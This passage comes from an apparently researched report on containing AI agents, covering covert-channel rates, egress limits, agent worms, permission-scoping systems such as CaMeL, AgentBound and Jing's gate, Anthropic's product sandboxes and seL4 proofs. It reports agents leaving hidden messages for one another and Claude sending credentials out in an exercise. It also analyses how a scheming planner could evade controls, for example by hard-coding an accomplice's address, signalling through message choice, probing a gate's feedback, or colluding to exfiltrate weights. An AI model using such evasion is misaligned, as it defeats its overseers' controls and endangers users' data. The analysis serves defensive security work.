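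Modern isolation hasn't eliminated these channels. In OpenAI's October 2026 tests, agents could communicate between isolated machines when asked to, though most of the channels were slow, according to *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

How much a slow channel matters depends on the size of the secret. A channel that carries $R$ bits a second leaks a secret of $S$ bits in $S/R$ seconds. The table compares a 256-bit key, a 100-character instruction (800 bits) and a terabyte (8 trillion bits). A terabyte is a plausible size for the weights of a large AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model.

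| Rate | 256-bit key | 100-character instruction | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 13 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1 megabyte a day | 3 seconds | 9 seconds | 2,700 years |
| 100 million bits a second (an ordinary office connection) | almost instant | almost instant | 22 hours |

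A megabyte a day is about 93 bits a second, just below the rate that the Department called high. That limit seems strict for an agent that writes code or reports, and it is strict for model weights, since a thief who used the whole allowance for a year would have only 365 megabytes, or less than 0.04% of the terabyte. But the same allowance could carry 31,250 256-bit encryption keys every day. Even at the rate that the Department found acceptable in most settings, one key could leak in just over four minutes.

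Rate limits therefore protect large assets such as model weights, but do little to stop passwords, keys or short instructions from getting out. Many assets lie in between. At a limit of one megabyte a day, stealing a one-gigabyte customer database would take 1,000 days. But a thief may only want the records of the 10,000 richest customers, which would take one day at 100 characters each.

How well a limit protects the weights also depends on whether it applies to each agent or to all of them together. If 1,000 agents can each send a megabyte a day and they work together, the terabyte leaves in 1,000 days instead of 2,700 years. Operators should therefore limit the total leaving the place where the weights are stored, as well as the amount each agent sends. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would also cut the time to a quarter.

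A company that sells access to its model has a harder problem, because so much data leaves legitimately. If ten million users each receive 100 kilobytes of text a day, a terabyte leaves every day. An overall limit can't be much lower than that without cutting off customers. The company can still limit each account, which helps because a hostile model would have to send the weights to accounts that an accomplice controls. The accomplice might open many accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the company can tell which accounts are controlled by the same person.

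### Egress limits as a defence

Anthropic applied this reasoning to its own weights in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These included preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the computing environments that held the weights. The company argued that because weights are very large, a low enough rate would give it time to notice a thief who had already broken in. The limit would therefore be much less useful to a company that never monitored its outgoing traffic.

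Guidance for agents tends to focus more on where data can go than on how much can leave. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists network egress controls as mandatory, because an agent that can't contact arbitrary sites can't send them data without exploiting another flaw. Cloudflare's containers start without internet access, and the customer's own code has to handle every outgoing request. Such restrictions protect short secrets better than rate limits do, because an agent that can't contact an attacker's server can't send it even one password.

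However, the agent may be able to leave the password somewhere that the attacker can read. Cloudflare warns customers that "every opening is also a way out". In *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, Willison (2026), a software developer who tests such tools, describes Anthropic's account of the risks it had missed in its own products, including a way to get data out through its programming interface. A list of allowed destinations therefore has to specify what the agent may do at each one, and who else can read what it leaves there.

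A better defence for some short secrets is to keep them out of the agent's reach. If an agent needs a password to use a code-hosting site, the operator can give it a meaningless placeholder, which a separate program outside the sandbox replaces with the real password when an approved request leaves. Willison explains that code inside the sandbox then never has the real secret, which makes it harder for malicious code to send it elsewhere. Cloudflare and NVIDIA recommend versions of this approach. Anthropic argues, in nearly the same terms as the strong claim about least privilege, that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a user, an attacker or the model's own ingenuity.

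Keeping the password in an outside program hides it from the agent, but the agent can still use the account by asking the program to make requests on its behalf. The program should therefore approve only the requests the agent needs for its job. The method also doesn't help when the agent has to work with the secret itself. For example, an agent that negotiates a price has to know the price, and one that summarises medical files has to read the diagnoses.

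### Agents that influence one another through shared services

Short instructions matter because an agent may send them to another agent. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), a post by a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers whether isolating each agent is enough if they all use the same services. Its main example is OpenAI's agents, which had separate sandboxes but used a shared store of software packages to post messages to each other.

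Green fears a worm, a harmful message that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. In the passage that Willison quotes, he argues that a worm needs a message that takes control of an agent and an agent that will carry the message to the next one. The instructions that OpenAI's agents left for one another changed what the recipients did. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on instructions when those instructions tell them to. He then asks readers to imagine email, Slack and shared documents in place of the package store, and many people's personal assistants in place of the training runs. The message could then spread without any sandbox failing.

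In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, two agents are isolated only if each would see the same things if the other did nothing. A service that both can write to and read from breaks this condition, even if the service works perfectly. Green is clearly right that putting each agent in a sandbox doesn't isolate the agents from one another. It is less certain that a worm would spread among personal assistants. The agents at OpenAI came from one company and worked in one environment, which may have made them unusually ready to follow one another's messages, while personal assistants run on different models and have different owners. But personal assistants also read messages from strangers all day, and attackers can study them for as long as they like. Green notes that nobody has yet seen such a self-copying message outside tests.

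A simple calculation shows what the spread depends on. Suppose each affected agent writes to $c$ others, and each recipient obeys the message and passes it on with probability $q$. Then one affected agent produces on average

$$r = cq$$

new ones. If $r$ is below 1, the worm dies out after reaching about $1/(1-r)$ agents, including the first. If it is above 1, the worm may keep growing until it runs out of new recipients. With 20 contacts and a 4% chance of success, $r$ is 0.8 and the worm reaches about five agents. With a 6% chance, $r$ is 1.2 and it can spread through the whole network.

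A filter that stops a third of the messages would bring $r$ back from 1.2 to 0.8. So even a mediocre filter might stop a worm, although it would protect a password poorly, since the password has to get past only once. But the calculation assumes that the filter stops messages at random. A real filter is likely to always catch some wordings and always miss others. A wording that it always misses would still spread at 1.2, and the other agents would receive that wording because each recipient copies it.

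### What it would cost to cut or filter those services

A shared store of software packages is probably the easiest service to make safe. Coding agents need packages to build and test programs, so removing the store would stop much of their work, but they rarely need to write to it. The operator can give the agents read-only access and have a trusted program fetch the packages, so the agents can't leave messages in the store.

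Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs and Linux machines, shows roughly what this involves. In *Package Manager Sandboxing*, Nesbitt (2026) describes how he and Homebrew's other maintainers are splitting installation into a phase that fetches packages with network access and writable storage, and a phase that installs them offline with read-only storage. Some packages run arbitrary code during installation, and their authors have until December 2027 to replace it with a fixed set of declared steps. Some vendors' installers still run outside the sandbox. The maintainers say that sandboxing mainly limits accidental damage and can't make untrusted software safe to run.

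An agent would also lose some flexibility. It often discovers halfway through a task that it needs another package, and would then have to wait for the trusted program to fetch it. If the operator updates the store once a day, the agent may wait a day for a new release, including one that fixes a security flaw. If the store fetches packages on request instead, an agent can send a small signal through its choice of requests, because other agents may be able to tell which packages have arrived. The operator can limit this by fetching only from a list that people have drawn up. These drawbacks seem bearable for most companies.

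Cutting off email or shared documents would sacrifice far more usefulness, because an agent's job is often to communicate. For example, an assistant can't answer its owner's email without reading it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes the commercial pressure to grant more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services, but such access is now routine. Anthropic argues that the downside of not deploying agents has grown large enough to favour adoption, as long as it can make the products safe.

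People could approve each message before it leaves. If a company has 100 agents that each send 50 messages a day, and each message takes one minute to review, the company needs 83 hours of review a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. The reviewers might not catch much either. NVIDIA warns that developers who must keep approving an agent's actions may get used to it and approve risky ones without looking. A program can review messages faster, but it consistently misses certain wordings.

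Another option is to restrict the form of the messages, as Lampson suggested for bills. Suppose two scheduling agents may exchange only a form with five fields, each with eight possible entries. There are 32,768 ways to fill it in, so one form carries at most 15 bits. The form is a strong defence against a worm because an agent can't use it to write a new instruction in plain language. It is weaker against theft, because 18 forms can carry a 256-bit key to anyone who knows the code. The agents also can't discuss anything the form's designer didn't foresee, which may be acceptable for booking meetings but not for negotiating a contract.

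Forms also work better against compromised models than against scheming ones. An outsider who wants to take over an agent has to send it new instructions, and 15 bits leave almost no room for them. Two copies of a scheming model might already share a goal and a way of reading each other's choices. One copy could then need only one bit to tell the other when to act. If a company fears this and can't do without the shared service, it should calculate one blast radius for all the agents that use the service, as if a single hostile agent held all their permissions.

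## Tests of permission systems built for AI agents

To calculate a blast radius, an operator needs a list of the agent's permissions. Somebody has to draw up that list for each job and write the software that enforces it. Since 2025, several researchers have built and tested systems that do this. Their tests measure how much access a system removes or how many attacks it stops, and some also count the legitimate tasks it breaks. Most of the tests assume that the data or the tools are hostile and that the model planning the work is honest, so their success rates are weaker evidence about scheming models than they may appear.

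### Why the minimum is hard to specify

The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, and other people can check that list against the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has only its user's request and works out the steps as it goes. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the minimum set of permissions changes. The new permissions have to be worked out from a conversation that may now contain text written by strangers. Wiping the agent's memory first would be secure, but the agent would lose track of its earlier work.

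Operators often avoid the problem by granting agents more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with a common type of broad access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would be enough for this task, but later tasks may involve fixing code or working in another repository. Agents also don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. In a test of 544 scenarios that the paper cites, 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

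They propose lending the agent extra permissions for a limited time and charging them to a budget. Permission to read might count as 1, to write as 3 and to administer as 9. The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. If the agent has already held a fraction $\phi$ of the combination, the multiplier is

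$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi},$$

which is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The system refuses the third at any price. A permission still counts towards the combination after it expires, because the agent may remember what it read.

A separate program tracks the budget, so the limit on extra access holds even if the planner is hostile. But a hostile planner has no reason to prefer permissions that use less of the budget, and could save it for the most harmful use the rules allow. The proposal is also untested.

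### Predicting permissions from the task

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could work out the minimum from a written task description. The test used 600 synthetic tasks for an invented company with six departments. There were 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing people outside the company, and each task came with a list of the ones it needed. The system grants a permission only if three parts agree:

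- **The role ceiling** lists everything that a department's staff may ever use.
- **The task classifier**, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, reads the description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- **The prohibitions** remove one permission from a dangerous pair, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy allows that department to combine them.

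Noyan gave the four riskiest permissions 3 points each, the next eight 2 points and the last three 1 point, so an agent with all 15 has 31 points of access. On the 100 tasks kept back for testing, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of these points on average, and the whole system removed 84.4%. The classifier removed 78.3% of the points the role ceiling had left, and the prohibitions removed no more. The 78.3% figure is a fairer measure of the classifier because most companies already have some role limits.

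After these cuts, the average task still had 4.85 points of access, of which only about 0.53 were unnecessary. Tasks needed nearly 90% of the remaining access, so a better classifier could remove very little more without breaking tasks.

In 23 of the 100 tasks, the system took away at least one permission that the task needed. The 84.4% figure includes these mistakes as reductions in risk, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

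Before the test, Noyan set two requirements for deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the different permissions. The table shows how the classifier did on its own at several settings, and how Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, did on the same job.

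| Classifier and setting | Unnecessary access per task (points) | Tasks that kept every needed permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, strictest | 0.42 | 73% | 0.941 |
| Small model, recommended | 0.53 | 79% | 0.915 |
| Small model, loosest | 0.97 | 84% | 0.832 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 78% | 0.895 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 90% | 0.697 |

No setting met both halves of the standard. The closest one used a fixed list instead of the small model to decide about external email. Precision rose to 0.940, but 18% of tasks still lost a permission they needed. Noyan attributes this to permissions that are too coarse. "Read the database" covers both harmless and highly sensitive records, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other.

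The prohibitions matter only if the classifier fails. If an attacker bypassed it completely, the prohibitions would cut the access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and leave the other three unchanged. They would also block between 6% and 31% of the legitimate tasks in the three departments they protect. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both halves of the forbidden pair. A system that waited until the agent tried to use the second half would allow nearly all of these tasks, but Noyan has not tested one.

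All the task descriptions were legitimate, and no agent carried out any of the tasks. The results therefore show how much access a hostile agent would have had, but not what it could have done with that access.

### Whether the benefit lasts as agents improve

Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however clever it is, and so expects the results to hold as agents become more capable. The classifier wouldn't need to improve either, because it judges the user's request, not the agent's work. This argument is a quantified version of the strong claim about least privilege. The percentage would be the same for any agent given the same 100 tasks, because the calculation doesn't involve the agent.

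However, the percentage measures access, and harm doesn't fall in proportion to access. The invented company lets its finance staff read the database and email outsiders because auditors need figures. An agent asked to send those figures keeps both permissions, so it can leak whatever it can read, even if the system has removed most of the other 13 permissions.

Operators are also likely to give more capable agents broader tasks. An agent that closes a company's quarterly accounts needs more permissions than one that looks up a single invoice, so the share of access that the system can remove would fall. The agent may also act through people and programs that have more access, which the points don't measure.

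The classifier relies on task descriptions being truthful, and Noyan concedes that it will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". This may be a modest problem while employees write the descriptions. But when agents write tasks for other agents, a hostile agent could ask for the permissions it wants by describing a task that needs them.

Some evidence also suggests that the permissions an agent still has are more dangerous when the agent is more capable. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models against 500 attacks each in two set-ups. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate into misusing their privileges, because they were better at following complicated instructions. Making the agent write a plan first helped three of the four models. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but Anthropic has noticed something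 similar in its own models. The more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways round restrictions, including ways that nobody had thought to forbid.

So the benefit should last for any access the system withholds, as long as nobody else grants that access and the enforcement software works. But the model may well become able to do more harm with the access it still has.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

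Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning, 2025) tries to stop instructions hidden in what an agent reads from influencing what the agent does. It uses two language models, a privileged one that plans and a quarantined one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple plan of the kind CaMeL produces, for a user who wants to send Bob the message "Meeting at 3pm" when Bob's address is somewhere in a company chat channel.

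1. The privileged model reads the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and labels them with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and gets back an email address.
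4. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from untrusted material. The privileged model never sees it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the action. If the policy objects, the system can block the action or ask the user to confirm it, according to TechSpot, a technology news site.

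Suppose an attacker posts a chat message that tells the agent to delete the channel. The message may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't delete anything, and the privileged model never reads the message. The attacker might instead post a false address for Bob. The plan would then run as written but use the wrong address, which is why CaMeL needs labels and policies as well as two models.

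A policy can stop this attack by refusing to send messages to any address that came from an untrusted source, a rule Nikolaou and colleagues give as an example. But Bob's real address also comes from the chat channel, so the rule blocks the honest task too unless the user steps in. A CaMeL policy can be strict enough to stop the attack or loose enough to allow the task, but it can't do both using the labels alone.

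Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that one was a false alarm, because the benchmark counted the agent's quotation of some hotel reviews as a successful attack. In the other, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following a document that the attacker controlled. CaMeL's designers had excluded such cases from their security claims.

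Reports differ on how many tasks CaMeL can still complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack with its policies on but completed far fewer tasks, while attacks got through with the policies off.

Some of this disagreement may come from differences in set-up. The privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it needs to know their format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include the format, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL performed reasonably only after researchers had added it. They consider this a modest job that an operator does once for each set of tools. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than simpler defences, because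 it writes a program, runs it, corrects errors and calls a second model.

### The same task with a hostile planner

Now suppose the chat messages are harmless but the privileged model is hostile. The user makes the same request about Bob, but nothing forces the model to write the program the user wanted.

A hostile model could put an accomplice's address directly into the program. In the version by Nikolaou and colleagues, fixed text in a program counts as trusted because it didn't come from outside material. The rule about recipients would therefore allow a message to the accomplice, even though it blocks the honest plan, which takes Bob's address from the chat. If the agent also had a tool for removing users, the model could write Bob's name into a command to remove him. The sample rule for that tool would allow this because it only requires the name to come from a trusted source.

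Other systems that track where data comes from have the same gap. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents one called PACT and explicitly excludes cases where the model calls a dangerous tool using trusted constants. The exclusion is reasonable for a defence against hostile data, but it leaves out much of what a hostile planner would do.

Some of CaMeL's protections don't depend on the planner's goals, because the interpreter enforces them. If the program tries to send the chat messages to the accomplice, the messages' labels still show who may read them, and a policy that compares the recipient with those labels will block the transfer. The quarantined model still has no tools, and the program can't use a tool that the operator never connected.

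The labels protect better against copying data than against signalling it. A hostile program might reveal whether the chat mentions a merger by choosing between two harmless messages. To stop this, the interpreter has to treat everything that depends on the chat, including the choice of message, as if it contained the chat. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python make it hard to establish strong guarantees against such leaks, and recommends a simpler language designed for the purpose.

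The separation between plan and data can also fail, because it relies on the planner to decide the steps before anyone reads the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that this happened in two of the reruns without policies. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program that let the file's contents determine which tools to use, and the attacks succeeded. That planner was trying to be helpful, but a hostile one could write a similar program without such a request.

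If the planner is hostile, CaMeL works as a reference monitor with unusually detailed rules. The set of permissions $P$ contains the actions that its policies allow, and the blast radius is the harm from the worst program the model could build from those actions. This harm may still be far smaller than for an agent with no such checks. But policies written to guard against hostile data mostly check where a value came from. Against a hostile planner, they must also check whether an action is acceptable when every value comes from a trusted source, and those rules are much harder to write for a general-purpose agent.

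Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that helps with some of these cases by examining the whole program before it runs. The check can enforce rules about the order of events, such as rejecting any plan that disconnects a computer from the network without approval from the company's incident team. It gives the same answer whether the planner is honest or hostile. When a plan fails, however, the software sends the planner a description of the problem and requests a corrected version. A hostile planner could use this feedback, which an honest one needs, to learn which rules it has to work around.

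A formal definition may eventually make such comparisons easier. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes one that allows for the worst possible behaviour by the language model within a stated threat model. An agent is secure under this definition if injected instructions reveal nothing to an attacker that a reference agent wouldn't also reveal. This sensibly permits leaks that the task requires, such as a negotiator's answers to a buyer. But the definition covers only leaks, and a hostile planner can also delete or falsify data.

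### Limits on tools and limits on actions

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts an agent's tools instead of its plan. Many agents connect to their tools through MCP servers, small programs that follow a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. These servers often run with all of the user's privileges. AgentBound requires each server to declare the access it needs, as a phone app does, and runs it in a container that blocks everything else. The design assumes that the agent behaves as intended and that the servers may be malicious.

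In the tests, AgentBound blocked all nine attacks that tried to go beyond the declared limits, and none of those that stayed within them. One attack it missed led the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The agent was allowed to make transfers, and AgentBound didn't check who received the money. An attacker who controls a server can often choose which kind of attack to use, so AgentBound's protection depends heavily on how much harm the declared limits allow.

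Bühler and colleagues don't report how many legitimate tasks their limits would break, but their test of automatically written permission declarations gives some idea. For 48 servers, they compared these declarations with ones people had written, and 787 of the 816 entries matched. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the software had left out a permission the human author thought necessary. Since AgentBound blocks anything undeclared, each such omission could break a function until somebody noticed. They also report that developers found 80.9% of the declarations correct, but most of the 96 developers contacted never replied, and the figure is based on about 21 verdicts.

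In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) assumes that the agent itself is the adversary, which is the assumption that matters most for scheming models. A planner proposes each action, and a gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks for human approval. A separate program carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. An approval works only once and only for the exact file the gate checked. The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the records.

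Jing tested 117 ways of disguising forbidden operations. With no gate, 98.3% succeeded. A simple gate that looked for forbidden text reduced this to 43.6%, the full system to 30.8%, and the full system with the operating system's sandbox to 7.7%, or nine of the 117. Much of the protection therefore came from ordinary isolation, which an operator could use without building the rest of the system. The system with the sandbox also let through 23.0% of undisguised dangerous operations. These figures count every request for human approval as granted, which is a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

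The system refused less legitimate work than in Noyan's test. It refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of them. All six failed because the sandbox allowed the agent to write in fewer places than the gate did, so making the two lists of allowed places match might recover some of these tasks.

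Instructions in the prompt did far worse at stopping attacks. Jing told three commercial models to get approval before doing anything dangerous, and 94.7% of the disguised operations still got through. If every approval request counts as granted, each model held up at most 3.3% of a smaller sample of legitimate tasks, compared with 11.1% for the full system. But two of the three often asked for approval of legitimate tasks, one in 62.7% of calls.

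Most of the figures for the full system come from calculating its decisions without carrying out the operations. Jing ran 94 of the attacks on the real sandbox, and 66 gave usable results. Five of these (7.6%) took effect, close to the calculated rate of 7.7%, but the calculation had not predicted any of those five. The close match is therefore weak evidence that the calculation can identify the weak points. One of the five was a genuine escape that deleted a file outside the agent's workspace.

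The 7.7% rate also isn't a hostile agent's chance of success. An agent that can make many attempts needs only one method that works, and a capable one may find methods that aren't among the 117. Blocking most of the methods is still useful, because the agent may have to fail several times before it succeeds, and each failure leaves a record that the auditor might notice. An operator protecting a valuable asset should ask what an agent could reach with the nine remaining methods.

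| System | Who may be hostile | Attacks | Legitimate tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-by-task permissions (Noyan) | The agent | None tried | 23% lost a needed permission |
| CaMeL | The data that the agent reads | Two successes in its own AgentDojo test | Reports conflict |
| AgentBound (Bühler and colleagues) | The tools | Blocked all nine outside the limits, none inside | No figure |
| Separation of duties (Jing) | The agent | 7.7% succeeded | 11.1% |

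The tests used different tasks and attacks, so the numbers in the table can't be used to rank the systems. Only Jing's test both treats the agent as hostile and tries attacks, but it used a fixed list of operations in place of a model planning against its operators, and it left out agents that collude. None of the four tests shows what a capable model would do if it wanted to defeat the limits and had weeks to study them.

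### How Anthropic limits Claude in its products

Laboratory tests also provide little information about the compromises a company makes when it has customers. In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains its Claude models in three products. It divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the potential damage "only grows as capabilities and access expand". In April 2026, Anthropic had decided not to release one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because this potential damage was too great.

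In the formal argument, the blast radius depends only on the agent's permissions. Anthropic's version also grows with the model's capability, which is probably more useful for a company making decisions. The worst outcome that permissions allow may be one that only next year's model is capable of causing.

The three products balance safety and usefulness differently. In the chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and can't access the user's computer. This limits potential damage the most, but it also limits what Claude can do. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's machine. Its sandbox lets it write only in the project folder and blocks network access by default, which allowed Anthropic to cut approval prompts by 84%. Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge technical commands. It runs code in a virtual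 machine (a software imitation of a separate computer) that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

According to Anthropic, the standard isolation software in these products has been dependable, and the failures came from components Anthropic wrote itself. Cowork restricts outgoing traffic but allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in a user's folder could therefore make Claude upload the user's other files to an outsider's Anthropic account, without breaking out of the virtual machine or contacting an unapproved address. Anthropic now accepts requests from a virtual machine only if they carry the credential it issued to that machine.

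During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful set of instructions. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The model's own safeguards didn't help because the instructions came from the user and so didn't look suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and on which files Claude could read would have worked. This is good evidence for permission limits as a defence against compromised models, since those limits would have worked even if nobody recognised the attack.

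Anthropic also loosened some limits to make Cowork more reliable. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product became unusable. Anthropic then moved the part of the agent that plans and talks to the user outside, and now runs only code inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code.

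It also moved locally installed MCP servers outside the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine no longer limits what Claude can do through those servers, so their safety depends more on which ones the customer's administrators allow.

Tight isolation also makes it harder for companies to monitor the agent. Their security software normally monitors what programs do on each employee's computer, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event records afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

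## Whether the enforcement software can be made free of exploitable flaws

The bound on harm holds only if the enforcement layer executes the permitted actions and nothing else. Anderson's panel wanted a reference monitor small enough for people to check completely, but the operating systems of 1972 were far too large. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a mathematical proof about seL4, a kernel that is small enough. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine every limit the rest of the system enforces. seL4 is the strongest evidence that engineers can build an enforcement layer without exploitable flaws.

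### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 does very little. It divides memory and processor time among programs, passes messages between them, and controls access with capabilities, the kind of reference that Hardy recommended after the compiler overwrote the billing file. Device drivers and most other services run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. That leaves 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in the processor's own instructions.

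Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, wrote a precise specification of what the kernel may do and proved that the C code conforms to it. For a starting state $s$ and a sequence of events $a$, such as requests from programs, let $C(s,a)$ be the set of results that the code can produce and $A(s,a)$ the set that the specification allows. They proved that

$$C(s,a) \subseteq A(s,a) \qquad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

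The proof means that no request, even a malformed one, can make the kernel do something outside its specification, and that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. Unlike testing, which can only try some of the possible sequences of events, the proof covers all of them, including any that only a future AI model would think of.

The team wrote 200,000 lines of proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools, and the team expected that a similar proof for a new kernel would take about six.

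Before the main proof work on the C code began, student projects and a version for another type of processor had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144, so ordinary use had exposed only a tenth of the 160. Most of those the proof exposed were simple slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. Experts had written the code from a very detailed design, yet it had one defect for every 54 lines.

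The specification could still be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. Later proofs partly address this by showing that the specification has certain security properties. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell and colleagues, 2011) proves upper bounds on what a program can change and on how its authority can grow. In a suitably configured system, no program's authority increases at all. seL4 lets programs pass on capabilities much as the take-grant model does, so this result answers, for a real kernel, the kind of safety question that Harrison and colleagues showed to be undecidable in general.

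Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, then proved that the kernel enforces confidentiality, using a version of noninterference. They assumed that every program that runs after start-up is malicious, that the programs all work together, and that they know the kernel's code and the system's configuration. These assumptions suit a hostile AI agent well. They also found several ways to leak information, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years.

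The table gives the effort as recounted by Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

| Proof | What it establishes | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the C code | The kernel does only what its specification allows | 20.5 person-years, including 9 for general tools |
| Integrity | Programs change only what they are authorised to change | 7.4 person-months |
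| Confidentiality | Programs learn only what they are authorised to learn, leaving timing aside | 40.7 person-months |
| Correctness of the compiled program | The machine code does what the C code says | About 2 person-years |

The two security proofs were much cheaper because the team could reason about the specification, which is far simpler than the code. Writing the kernel and proving the code correct cost $362 a line. The industry's rule of thumb for a conventional security certification, which gives less assurance, was $1,000 a line. (The 2009 paper put it at $10,000, which the later one corrects as a typing error.)

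### What the proofs take for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that the assembly code is correct, including the parts that manage the processor's caches. They leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code, so only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C are verified, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. They also assume that no device other than the processor writes to memory in harmful ways. Many disks and network cards can write to memory directly, so somebody has to verify their drivers too, or the proof no longer applies.

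The developers review the unverified parts by hand, and other researchers have shown that proofs about assembly code and hardware management are possible. Even without such proofs, an exhaustive list of assumptions lets a security team spend its time on a few hundred lines of assembly and the start-up code instead of the whole kernel. But a proof about software can't rule out a faulty processor. In 2018, researchers disclosed flaws in most modern processors that let one program infer another's data.

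The confidentiality proof applies more narrowly, to a machine with one processor core, direct memory access by devices switched off, and communication channels that stay fixed after start-up. The servers that run AI agents usually have dozens of cores. Some of the proofs also don't hold on every type of processor. The 2026 seL4 summit included talks on extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors and on a preliminary idea for proving a version that manages many cores (seL4, 2026).

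Timing is the most serious omission from seL4's confidentiality proof for anyone who wants to keep secrets from an agent. The proof covers information that programs could leave in the kernel's memory, but not signals they could send by affecting how long things take. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully close such channels on ordinary modern hardware, and that operators can only slow them down. In 2026, a team at the University of New South Wales was still trying to prove that seL4 can block them. The integrity proof doesn't depend on timing, so seL4 currently gives a stronger guarantee against an agent altering another program's data than against it learning about that data.

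### How much code has to be trusted

Linux, the kernel under most agent sandboxes, has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one machine runs only a fraction of them. In a container, the host's Linux kernel keeps the agent apart from other programs. A virtual machine adds another barrier, the virtual machine monitor, which is the program that runs it. QEMU, a widely used monitor, has well over a million lines. Firecracker, which Amazon designed to be small, has roughly 50,000. Both normally run on Linux, so an operator still has to trust part of Linux.

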